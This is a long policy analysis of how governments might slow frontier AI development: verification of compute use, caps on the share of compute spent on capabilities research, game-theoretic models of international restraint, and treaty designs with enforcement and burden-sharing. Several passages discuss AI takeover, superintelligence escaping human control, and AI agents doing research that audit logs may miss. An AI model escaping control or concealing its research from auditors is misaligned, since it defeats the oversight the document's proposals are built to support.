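FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while commercial services normally use rounded decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's preferred words, and none matched completely. Under an exact-match rule, an honest company that served the ordinary version would have failed every time. A looser rule would accept more honest replies but prove less. A proof about one reply also does not show whether other chips were being used for training.

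Proofs for training are further from being available. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang acknowledge that no technical method for verifying training exists yet, but dispute the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for the largest models.

A neutral facility would avoid some of these technical difficulties by having a third party examine the data. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that Australia provide verification for AI agreements. A few shared facilities would be easier to guard than a sealed room in every data centre, but companies would have to send their most valuable data abroad, and Cankaya thinks practically no leaks to the other side could be tolerated. China might also object that Australia is an American ally and ask for a facility in a country it trusts more, but the United States would have to trust that country too.

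## Caps on the share of compute spent on AI research

An allocation cap limits the share of a company's compute that may go towards making AI more capable. The company can still keep its data centres, build new ones and sell as much AI as customers will buy. Unlike a limit on training runs, the cap also covers the experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that delaying only the large runs creates a "software overhang", in which researchers keep finding improvements and AI abilities could jump as soon as a regulator approves the next run. In the meantime, somebody could steal the unused improvements.

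In November 2026, Larsen and Dean, Lifland's colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, published a plan for AI companies' compute. Under the plan, companies would first account for all their compute in "verified compute allocation disclosures", then shift much of it from research to serving customers and safety work.

### Accounting for every GPU-hour

Each company would log every job on its chips in a database, measuring compute in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). A research entry would list the job's owner, code and datasets, and any AI agent that started it. An inference entry would list the model, the amount of text and whether the output feeds into training. It would also include a transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

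The company would convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents and publish the conversion ratios. Otherwise it could understate its research compute by undervaluing the chips it uses for research.

AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean define "capabilities" work as anything that makes AI more capable, including experiments on algorithms, producing or filtering training data, training itself, and the company's own use of AI to support these. Spare chips and new racks that nobody has switched on count as idle.

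The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies its independent auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 research projects it had classified as non-capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities work, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including some of it, or 45% if the true share were 2%. A reader would still have to recognise the misclassified project from the company's own description.

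Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires. They then want it moved to financial reports or a new regulation, where a false statement carries serious liability.

### An example before and after a cap

Larsen and Dean illustrate the plan with an invented company, though its research share is close to what Anthropic reported for early 2026.

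| Use of compute | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts towards the cap, so the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%. The 1% in the table follows from that total. Customers receive about two and a half times as much compute as before, and safety and other non-capabilities research receives nearly three times as much.

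Customers would probably want the extra compute. The cost of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to figures from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. If every large developer released compute at once, prices would presumably fall, and developers would earn less from it than they would at today's prices.

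### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period in which AI automates AI research and so improves faster and faster) by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

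*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models what happens if a developer's research compute, including training, falls tenfold and then stays constant. It estimates that progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

In the model, a developer adds to its effective compute each year by the amount of training computation it performs multiplied by the efficiency of its software. A tenfold cut therefore slows progress tenfold at first. But the developer now takes longer to reach any given level of capability, and has more time to improve its software on the way. Better software makes up for some of the missing hardware, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. The eventual slowdown works out as

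slowdown = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β)),

where r is the factor by which research effort falls and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If r is 4 and β is 1, for example, the slowdown is about 6.3. If improvements get harder very quickly, the result approaches the full factor of 10.

Nobody has measured these inputs well. The forecasters polled AI researchers to estimate how much software progress depends on experiments. Most of the uncertainty in their result comes from the current rate of software progress, for which published estimates differ widely.

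*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Data from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families fit the theory, because time horizon rose with training compute at about the same rate in both. This supports a link between compute and ability, but results from two families of small and medium-sized models are not enough to predict what would happen to a frontier developer that lost most of its research compute.

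### When total compute keeps growing

The sixfold estimate assumes that research compute stays constant after the cut. Research compute would instead grow with the company's total compute if the cap applied to its share.

Suppose a company has 1 million H100-equivalents and uses 60% of them for research. A year later it has 2 million, and a new cap has halved the research share to 30%. It still has 600,000 for research, while the compute for other uses has grown from 400,000 to 1.4 million. The cap has prevented research compute from doubling but has not reduced it. If the company doubles its total compute again under the same cap, it will have 1.2 million for research, twice what it had at the start.

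OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled each year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate, a company that cut its research share from 66% to 15% would regain its original research compute in about 16 months, but would still have less than a quarter of what it would have had without the cap. So the cap delays growth in research compute by a little over a year, which is at least consistent with Larsen and Dean's estimate.

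A regulator could keep lowering the share of compute that companies may spend on AI research, or it could limit the amount. *How should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company puts into research and development. Setting the same fixed cap for every company would hold back the largest ones most and let smaller ones catch up. An equal percentage preserves the leaders' advantage, because 15% of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents is 255,000, which is more than a company with 200,000 has in total.

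A percentage cap also gives a company a reason to expand, since every 100 chips it adds for customers allow it another 15 or so for research. The rule therefore has to specify whose chips count toward the total. Google owns roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, of which Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. If Google could count its whole fleet, a 15% cap would allow 750,000 for research, nearly half of what Google DeepMind used.

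Growth in total compute also makes the end of a cap more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to Plan A, under which governments would pause software progress from about 2030 while companies kept adding chips. Total compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, an explosion that followed a breakdown of the deal in 2033 would be 25 times faster than one that followed a breakdown in 2030.

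An allocation cap has a milder version of this problem. If the company in the example dropped its cap after reaching 2 million chips, its research compute would immediately double. The company would have had those chips even without the cap, so the objection is mainly a reason to prefer limits on chips over limits on their use. The objection gets stronger the longer the cap lasts.

### Hard cases at the boundary

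Suppose a safety team tests a training method that makes a model notice and admit its own mistakes. This makes the model more honest, but also a better programmer. Larsen and Dean would count the experiment as capabilities work, because they count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The rule makes it harder to pass off product research as safety research. It also forces useful safety experiments like this one to compete with product research for a small allowance of compute, and a company under commercial pressure would probably drop some of them.

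An earlier plan, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, avoids the need to judge what research is for. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, and would have to publish the code and results of that research, with few exceptions. A company that used the 25% to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing their best methods if they had to publish them, which would make the safety work less relevant to frontier models. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies used all of it for capabilities research.

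A company might decide to train on customer data months after reporting the computation that produced it as customer service. For example, a programmer might use a coding assistant in March, and the company might decide in September to train on the recorded session. The rule would have to specify whether the company should correct its old disclosure or count the GPU-hours in September. The earlier plan is simpler because companies would agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data. Without the ban on buying data, an outside firm could generate training material as a paying customer and sell it back to the developer. Both promises would be easier to audit but would deprive developers of useful data.

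AI agents inside the company are harder to classify. The same agent might repair the billing system, which is ordinary business, and then rewrite the training code, which is capabilities research. The log would link each agent to the research jobs it started, so an auditor could follow the chain. But GPU-hours don't measure the quality of an agent's ideas. An agent might think of an important algorithm using very little compute, although testing the idea at scale would take much more and show up in the log. Staff could also do research with a rival's public model, and the rival would record that use as customer service. Lifland wants auditors to look for this, and for research that a company's own public models do for it.

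### How much error the cap can tolerate

Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures, but no trial has tested this.

If the 6% refers to total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. For a company of OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, the difference would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three weeks at 50% utilisation. That amount of computation is far above the MIRI draft's limit, but the discrepancy matters less under an allocation cap, since a cut from 66% to 21% still reduces research compute by two thirds.

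Even if nobody decides to deceive the auditor, employees who want more research compute could settle every doubtful case in their own favour. Larsen and Dean propose that companies state explicitly that they do not misclassify capabilities work or move it to outside compute. They expect that chief executives and boards who had to make such statements would check them carefully.

The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that training AI models and serving customers look alike from the outside. This is less of a problem for a domestic cap than for an agreement between rival states, because a government can give auditors access to a company's code, logs and staff. The article also warns that industries tend to capture their regulators. An auditor that the company chose and paid would be especially vulnerable to capture, but applying the same percentage cap to every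 company at least leaves little room to favour one of them.

### Waiting for a warning sign

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them, without imposing any restrictions yet. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from the dangerous research to safety work or to deploying existing AI more widely.

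Fist, Khan and colleagues are cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* because they are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the costs, especially if governments regulate badly. They therefore prefer measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research proved harmless. For now they want better information about automated research, and investment in verification. They would require disclosure of risk management but leave publication of general technical information voluntary.

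Both plans move compute to much the same places, so they differ mainly in timing. The conditional plan avoids slowing useful research if the danger never appears. But it requires a threshold that officials can measure and agree on before it is too late, and Fist and colleagues themselves warn that progress could accelerate with little warning. Lifland adds that a conditional plan still needs a way to check what companies do once the condition is met. That is a good reason to start the disclosures now, whether or not a cap follows.

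Evidence about the danger of an intelligence explosion is mixed. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the case against an imminent explosion, including Ramez Naam's argument that AI still automates only short pieces of research and that each further gain requires much more money and compute. But it also quotes METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, which guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in progress at Anthropic. METR based this guess partly on data that outsiders cannot see. If Naam is right, an early cap would delay better medicines and software for little gain in safety.

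Another drawback, which the AI Futures Project acknowledges, is that a constant cap adds most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. Extra time would be worth more later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. One alternative is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research. This would slow progress less at first and more as AI became better at research.

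Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause but proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the number he uses, the voluntary waits would total 84 days and the legal ones 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because older models and human researchers could keep working with all the company's compute.

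An American cap would also reduce the American lead over China. ChinaTalk reports an estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. If both sides now spend the same share on research, an American cut from 66% to 15% would leave the American laboratories with three to four times as much research compute. Chinese developers appear to spend a larger share on research, so the remaining advantage would probably be smaller. ChinaTalk predicts that such restrictions would use up a substantial part of the American lead but not all of it.

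## Why countries would restrict compute only together

An American cap on AI research would reduce the United States' lead over China without getting anything from China in return. If only one country limits training runs or chips, it likewise loses revenue, investment and military advantage, and it remains exposed to any superintelligence its rivals build.

### What a pause alone would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. ChinaTalk's more recent estimate of the Chinese lag is almost the same. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years.

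A Chinese company would need six months to match current American models, and nobody knows how much longer it would need to build superintelligence. If Chinese developers kept up their present speed, an American pause would delay superintelligence by about the length of the American lead. The delay could be longer because, once they had caught up, they would have no more advanced American work to learn from. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That gap would matter more if progress came to depend mainly on hardware.

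A partial halt could also change who builds superintelligence first. MIRI points out that the most cautious developers would slow down while the reckless ones went ahead. Researchers might move to countries without restrictions, and companies might send forbidden work there. Companies facing competition from unrestricted firms would lobby their governments against joining a halt.

These arguments are weaker for small steps that a country takes alone. A country with a six-month lead can pause for two months and still be ahead. It can also go first in the hope that others follow. In 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and three years later both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. But the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme.

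Leahy and Alfour reject a "leap of faith" on data centres and call a national construction ban "unilateral disarmament". They still favour a unilateral ban on superintelligence. These positions are consistent if superintelligence is uncontrollable, because a country that gives it up loses nothing it could have used, while a country that gives up data centres loses something useful.

### Two possible games

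A simple model helps explain when two countries could both hold back. Each country chooses whether to restrain its AI development or race, and a higher payoff is better for that country. Country A's payoff comes first in each pair, and x is the payoff from racing while the other country restrains itself.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, x |
| A races | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

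Suppose x is 4, because a country that builds superintelligence alone gains a lasting advantage. If B restrains itself, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves.

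A promise does not solve this problem, because each side gains by breaking it. Enforcement has to bring x below 3, so the expected penalty for racing must be more than 1. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a violation, the penalty must be more than 2.

Now suppose x is only 2, because superintelligence endangers the country that builds it as well as everybody else. If B restrains itself, A gets 3 from restraint and 2 from racing, so it has no reason to cheat. But if B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing, so it races too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can therefore both be stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability q, restraint is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better if q is above one half. Reliable inspections can give each side that much confidence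 without any threat of punishment.

For other values of x, A restrains itself if

q > 1 / (4 − x).

A penalty that reduces x from 4 to 2.9 removes A's incentive to cheat if B keeps its word, but A would still need to be 91% sure that B will do so. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma therefore need assurance that others will comply as well as enforcement, and heavier penalties reduce how much assurance they need.

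### How beliefs about risk change the game

The value of x depends on how likely a government thinks it is that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. Suppose a superintelligence that obeys is worth 4 to a country that builds it alone, while one that escapes control costs that country 16. If the risk of losing control is d, then

x = 4(1 − d) − 16d.

At a 1% risk of disaster, racing alone is worth 3.8, and the country is in a prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, the figure that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, racing alone is worth 2, and assurance that others will hold back is enough for the country to do the same. The threshold is 5%. It rises to 12.5% if the payoff from losing control is −4 instead of −16, so governments can agree on the probability of a disaster and still disagree about whether to race. The numbers are invented, and a real disaster would also lower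 the payoffs in the other outcomes where somebody races.

Two governments may also disagree about the risk. If A puts it at 1% and B at 10%, A will race whatever B does. B knows this, so it races too, even though it would have kept an agreement with an equally worried partner. Both governments therefore have to be convinced of the danger, and each has to know that the other is.

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They regard a race to superintelligence as a loss for everyone and the incentives to cheat as illusory, so by their reasoning, assurance that others will also halt should be enough. Their draft agreement includes penalties and the use of force in case a government wrongly expects to benefit from superintelligence.

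Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma without outside enforcement, because a country that cheats loses the others' future cooperation. This works in trade, but it would work less well for superintelligence if the winner of a single race could dominate permanently. MIRI worries that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Other members of the agreement would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they were unsure of success and had their own chips, they might abandon the agreement and race too.

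### Agreements that wait for enough members

ControlAI proposes a conditional agreement, whose restrictions take effect only when a "critical mass" of countries has joined. In the two-country game, this removes the payoff of 0. If A signs and B does not, the restrictions do not bind A, and both get 1 from racing. If both sign and the agreement holds, both get 3. A government therefore loses nothing by signing, even if x is 4. Once the agreement is in force, however, governments are again tempted to cheat, so compliance is not certain.

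With more than two countries, the result depends on how many must join before the agreement takes effect. If it can start without a country, that country may prefer to stay outside and race while the members hold back. If it needs everybody, one reluctant government can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never taken effect. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed 55 countries with 55% of the world's emissions, and took effect within a year. But each country chose its own target, so joining required much less of them than accepting a compute limit would.

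Leahy and Alfour give no number for their critical mass. A threshold based on compute would be better than one based on the number of countries, since a hundred countries could join without owning many AI chips between them. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so an agreement that required half of it, counted by the owner's country, could not start without the United States.

The MIRI draft takes the opposite approach and begins with the United States and China, the first members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues expect that these two could attract nearly every other country through their influence, security guarantees and access to computing, with economic sanctions on those that refused. This avoids having to choose a threshold, but the agreement can't start until both governments want it.

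Another design starts with middle powers, countries that could not win a race for superintelligence but together have considerable economic weight. Their agreement would take effect once members accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. On rough 2024 figures, the European Union and India together would narrowly qualify, with about 21% of GDP and 23% of the population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily pass the GDP test but fail the population test, with only about 9% of the world's people.

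Middle powers would probably lose a race to superintelligence anyway, so they give up less by holding back. Members of an agreement would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside it and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would together tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, embargoes and finally total economic isolation. Acting together makes it harder for a superpower to single out one member for retaliation. A superpower that joined could then put pressure on its rival to follow.

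The 20% thresholds do not guarantee much control over chips. The EU and India would bring in ASML, but not TSMC or the South Korean memory makers. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for military protection, as most EU members do through NATO, so the coalition would be asking them to threaten their protector with an embargo. The plan is most plausible while superintelligence seems distant, because a superpower that expected to build it within a year might accept almost any temporary economic loss.

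| | MIRI draft | ControlAI's agreement | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and China | any countries | middle powers |
| Starts when | both governments agree | an unspecified critical mass has joined | members have 20% of world GDP and 20% of population |
| Pressure on outsiders | chip controls, sanctions, force as a last resort | export controls, sanctions, self-defence | trade limits rising to economic isolation, self-defence in extreme cases |
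| Depends most on | both governments fearing superintelligence | a threshold that includes the main owners of chips | members' control of the supply chain and willingness to defy allies |

### Who could punish a violation

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, demand that the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

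The council's voting rule makes this much weaker against its own members. Article III requires consensus for the council's decisions, and Article X specifically requires it for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. The United States and China could therefore each veto challenge inspections of their own sites. On a plain reading, neither could be found in violation without its own consent. American and Chinese inspectors would still have regular access to the other country's declared data centres, so the veto matters most for secret ones, which challenge inspections are meant to find.

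If the council cannot agree, its members can only act alone. Article XII allows any member to act against a state, inside or outside the agreement, on "credible evidence" that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. Members normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before moving to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A state that uses force must publicly explain its target and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or overthrow the other state's government. The council reviews the action, but again any member can block a decision.

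Sanctions have a mixed record against weapons programmes. MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a state that breaks a non-proliferation norm, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences did not stop it. They also list India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the treaty, among the states that acquired nuclear weapons. A single such failure might end a superintelligence treaty, although a nuclear treaty can survive a few.

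Sanctions on AI chips may work better than that record suggests. MIRI notes that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country cut off from new ones would gradually fall behind. This would require a coalition that includes nearly everyone who can make advanced chips. The threat of sanctions would be serious for a small country, weaker for China, which is developing its own supply chain, and slight for the United States unless its allies took part.

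Article XV is meant to stop countries from leaving in order to race. A member can withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, which is standard treaty language. During those months it must hand over or permanently disable all its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. For the United States, that would mean giving up the data centres that serve hundreds of millions of customers. A government planning to race would ignore this requirement, so only governments with no such plan are likely to comply.

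Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. Each side could install switches that permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner left the agreement. All of these safeguards would let members punish a country for leaving, but they would also let a hostile government disable a rival's economy during an unrelated crisis.

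### The danger of escalation

The right to use force may be the most dangerous part of any of these designs. Scher and colleagues argue that governments already use force this way with or without a treaty, and that written rules would limit abuse. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but the two countries most likely to build superintelligence do, so an airstrike on a data centre in either could start a nuclear war.

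Under Article XII, members are supposed to treat a justified strike as neither aggression nor provocation. The clause would not bind countries outside the agreement, and a member that had broken the agreement would hardly feel bound by it. A country that had been wrongly accused would have every reason to retaliate, and the limits of verification make false alarms likely. The draft requires other measures first, except in emergencies, but governments that feared a rapid intelligence explosion would be especially likely to see an emergency.

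A government's threat of force is most credible if that government believes superintelligence would kill everyone, because it would then see war as the smaller danger. The threat deters best if the other government shares that belief. A government that thinks superintelligence is safe and enormously valuable may see the threat as an attempt to keep it weak. The disagreement about risk that makes voluntary restraint impossible is therefore also the one most likely to lead to war. This gives governments a strong reason to share evidence about AI risk long before they discuss military enforcement.

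Removing the clause on force would reduce the danger of misuse but not the temptation to use force. ControlAI's own proposal includes a right of self-defence. An agreement can make force less likely by giving a worried government other ways to get answers, such as inspections, or by slowing development so that the government does not have to respond to a false alarm within hours.

### Sovereignty and concentrated power

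The MIRI draft would give countries outside the Executive Council little say. They could recommend amendments, but the United States and China could adopt changes alone, and these would apply to everyone. The council would appoint and dismiss the head of the technical body, and it could invite other members to join its discussions but not to vote. Countries that never signed would lose access to advanced chips and could face military action under rules they had not accepted.

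Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that AI changes quickly, that every additional veto makes it harder to respond, and that no agreement can work unless the two leading countries want it. They leave room for the council to expand, and suggest adding states with particular influence over AI development. The MIRI draft is also fairer than the NPT in one respect, because it applies the same training limits to all its members, while the NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons that it forbids to the rest. But the two leaders could agree to relax the limits when it suited them, and nobody else could stop them.

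dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports UN Secretary-General António Guterres's warning that two countries and a small number of companies hold the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, a concentration of power he called dangerous. A council of those two countries would write this imbalance into law. A middle-power coalition would spread authority more widely, but it has no direct control over the largest developers. One compromise would let the United States and China keep their vetoes over loosening the limits, but also require a majority of other members to agree.

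### Where governments stand

No two governments have agreed to limit AI compute. The first official American–Chinese dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, partly because the two sides expected different conversations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. Carnegie recommends that the United States keep refusing any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety commitments. The model supports some caution about such deals, because China could use the extra chips to race if it later abandoned its commitments.

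The US and Chinese governments resumed contact in 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the two had agreed to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not imply an interest in preventing superintelligence.

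Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that the two sides wanted to use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and warn each other of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After the meeting, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying that the countries should work together to ensure "that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

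Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their agreement that begins with joint declarations, research on verification and limited information sharing. In the second stage, the two governments would set up secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before major training runs. Limits would come only in the third stage. So far, the talks have produced something like a declaration and a channel, but the governments have not announced any exchange of reports or notice of training runs.

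Both governments still act as if they expect to gain from staying ahead. Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect their competition, and that a technological lead was the best American defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle it, though he said "we have to be careful". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over chips remain unresolved and that the leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

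American companies face a similar problem. In September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety, which states that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the only firm promise is to meet regularly to establish standards. The accord has no legal force and doesn't change the companies' commercial incentives, so each still risks losing business if it slows down alone.

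Talks among larger groups of countries have gone slowly. In November, countries negotiating on autonomous weapons at the UN agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Most supported work towards a treaty, but campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger terms. Governments have discussed these weapons for 14 years, and they are easier to describe than a superintelligence. At a summit in Barbados the same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to create a framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

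Some politicians support stronger measures. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, wrote in Persuasion in June that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers had called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban. French President Emmanuel Macron said in a message to the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. Restricting market access is the kind of economic pressure that a middle-power coalition would use, although a compute limit would require far more from the countries that imposed it.

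Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between America and China on the pace of AI development. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay in December, he proposed an international body to set AI standards, modelled on the boards that set standards for global finance. Such a body could settle how to count training compute and how to test for dangerous abilities before governments agreed to limit either.

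## Dividing the economic burden among countries

A single global limit on training would cost some countries far more than others. Under the MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, American companies would have to abandon the models they plan to sell next year, while a country with no AI developers would have no planned runs to cancel.

Whether a common threshold is fair depends on what governments want to equalise. Equal rules mean that every country obeys the same threshold. Equal sacrifice means that each gives up the same amount, or the same share of its income. Equal net benefit means that each gains the same amount from the lower risk, after subtracting its costs. A common threshold will rarely provide equal sacrifice or equal net benefit unless some countries compensate others.

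### An example with three countries

Suppose countries A, B and C are considering a limit that works only if all three accept it. A has most of the AI industry, B has some and C has very little. The figures are invented and could be in billions of dollars a year.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from the limit | 100 | 40 | 10 | 150 |
| Gain from lower risk | 90 | 60 | 50 | 200 |
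| Result with no transfer | −10 | +20 | +40 | +50 |
| Result with equal sacrifice | +40 | +10 | 0 | +50 |
| Result with equal net benefit | +16.7 | +16.7 | +16.7 | +50 |

The limit's total benefits exceed its costs by 50, but country A would lose 10 and therefore refuse. B and C together would gain 60, so they would rather pay A more than 10 and less than 60 than lose the agreement. If B pays A 10 and C pays A 20, A ends up with a net gain of 20, B with 10 and C with 20.

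Whether countries sign depends on how the transfer is split as well as on its total. If B and C shared a transfer of 50 equally, B would refuse, because it would pay 25 to gain only 20. Equal sacrifice requires each country to bear a cost of 50, so B pays A 10 and C pays A 40. C then gains nothing and has no reason to sign.

B and C could each afford to pay A the whole 11, so each would like the other to do it. If both wait, A stays out and everybody loses. A fund with agreed shares solves this, provided that the agreement takes effect only after the contributors have committed their money.

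### Who could measure the gains

A government can estimate some of its losses from company accounts, but its gain from lower risk is harder to estimate because it is the product of a probability nobody can measure and a value people disagree about.

Each government also has a reason to understate its gain. If A claims to gain only 50 instead of 90, it appears to need more than 50 in compensation, and B and C might still pay. If it claims to gain only 35, it appears to need more than 65, and the negotiations fail although a good agreement was available. B and C can likewise understate what the limit is worth to them. Auditors cannot check how worried a president is in the way they can check a company's revenue.

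Even honest governments could not settle by calculation how to divide the burden, because the result depends on how they value a life. If a limit lowers the probability of human extinction by one percentage point and every life is valued at $1 million, the gain is $3.4 trillion for the United States, with about 340 million people, and $14.5 trillion for India, with about 1.45 billion. If the value of a life instead rises in proportion to national income per person, the American gain is about seven times India's for the same reduction in risk.

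Negotiators would do better to agree on a formula based on population, income or chips, all of which they can measure, and then see whether each country accepts the result.

### Whether the richest AI power should be paid

In the example, B and C pay A, the country with the largest AI industry. A would most likely be the United States, and many governments would find it absurd to compensate one of the world's richest countries for not endangering them. Payment might also encourage other countries to build data centres so that they can be paid to restrict them.

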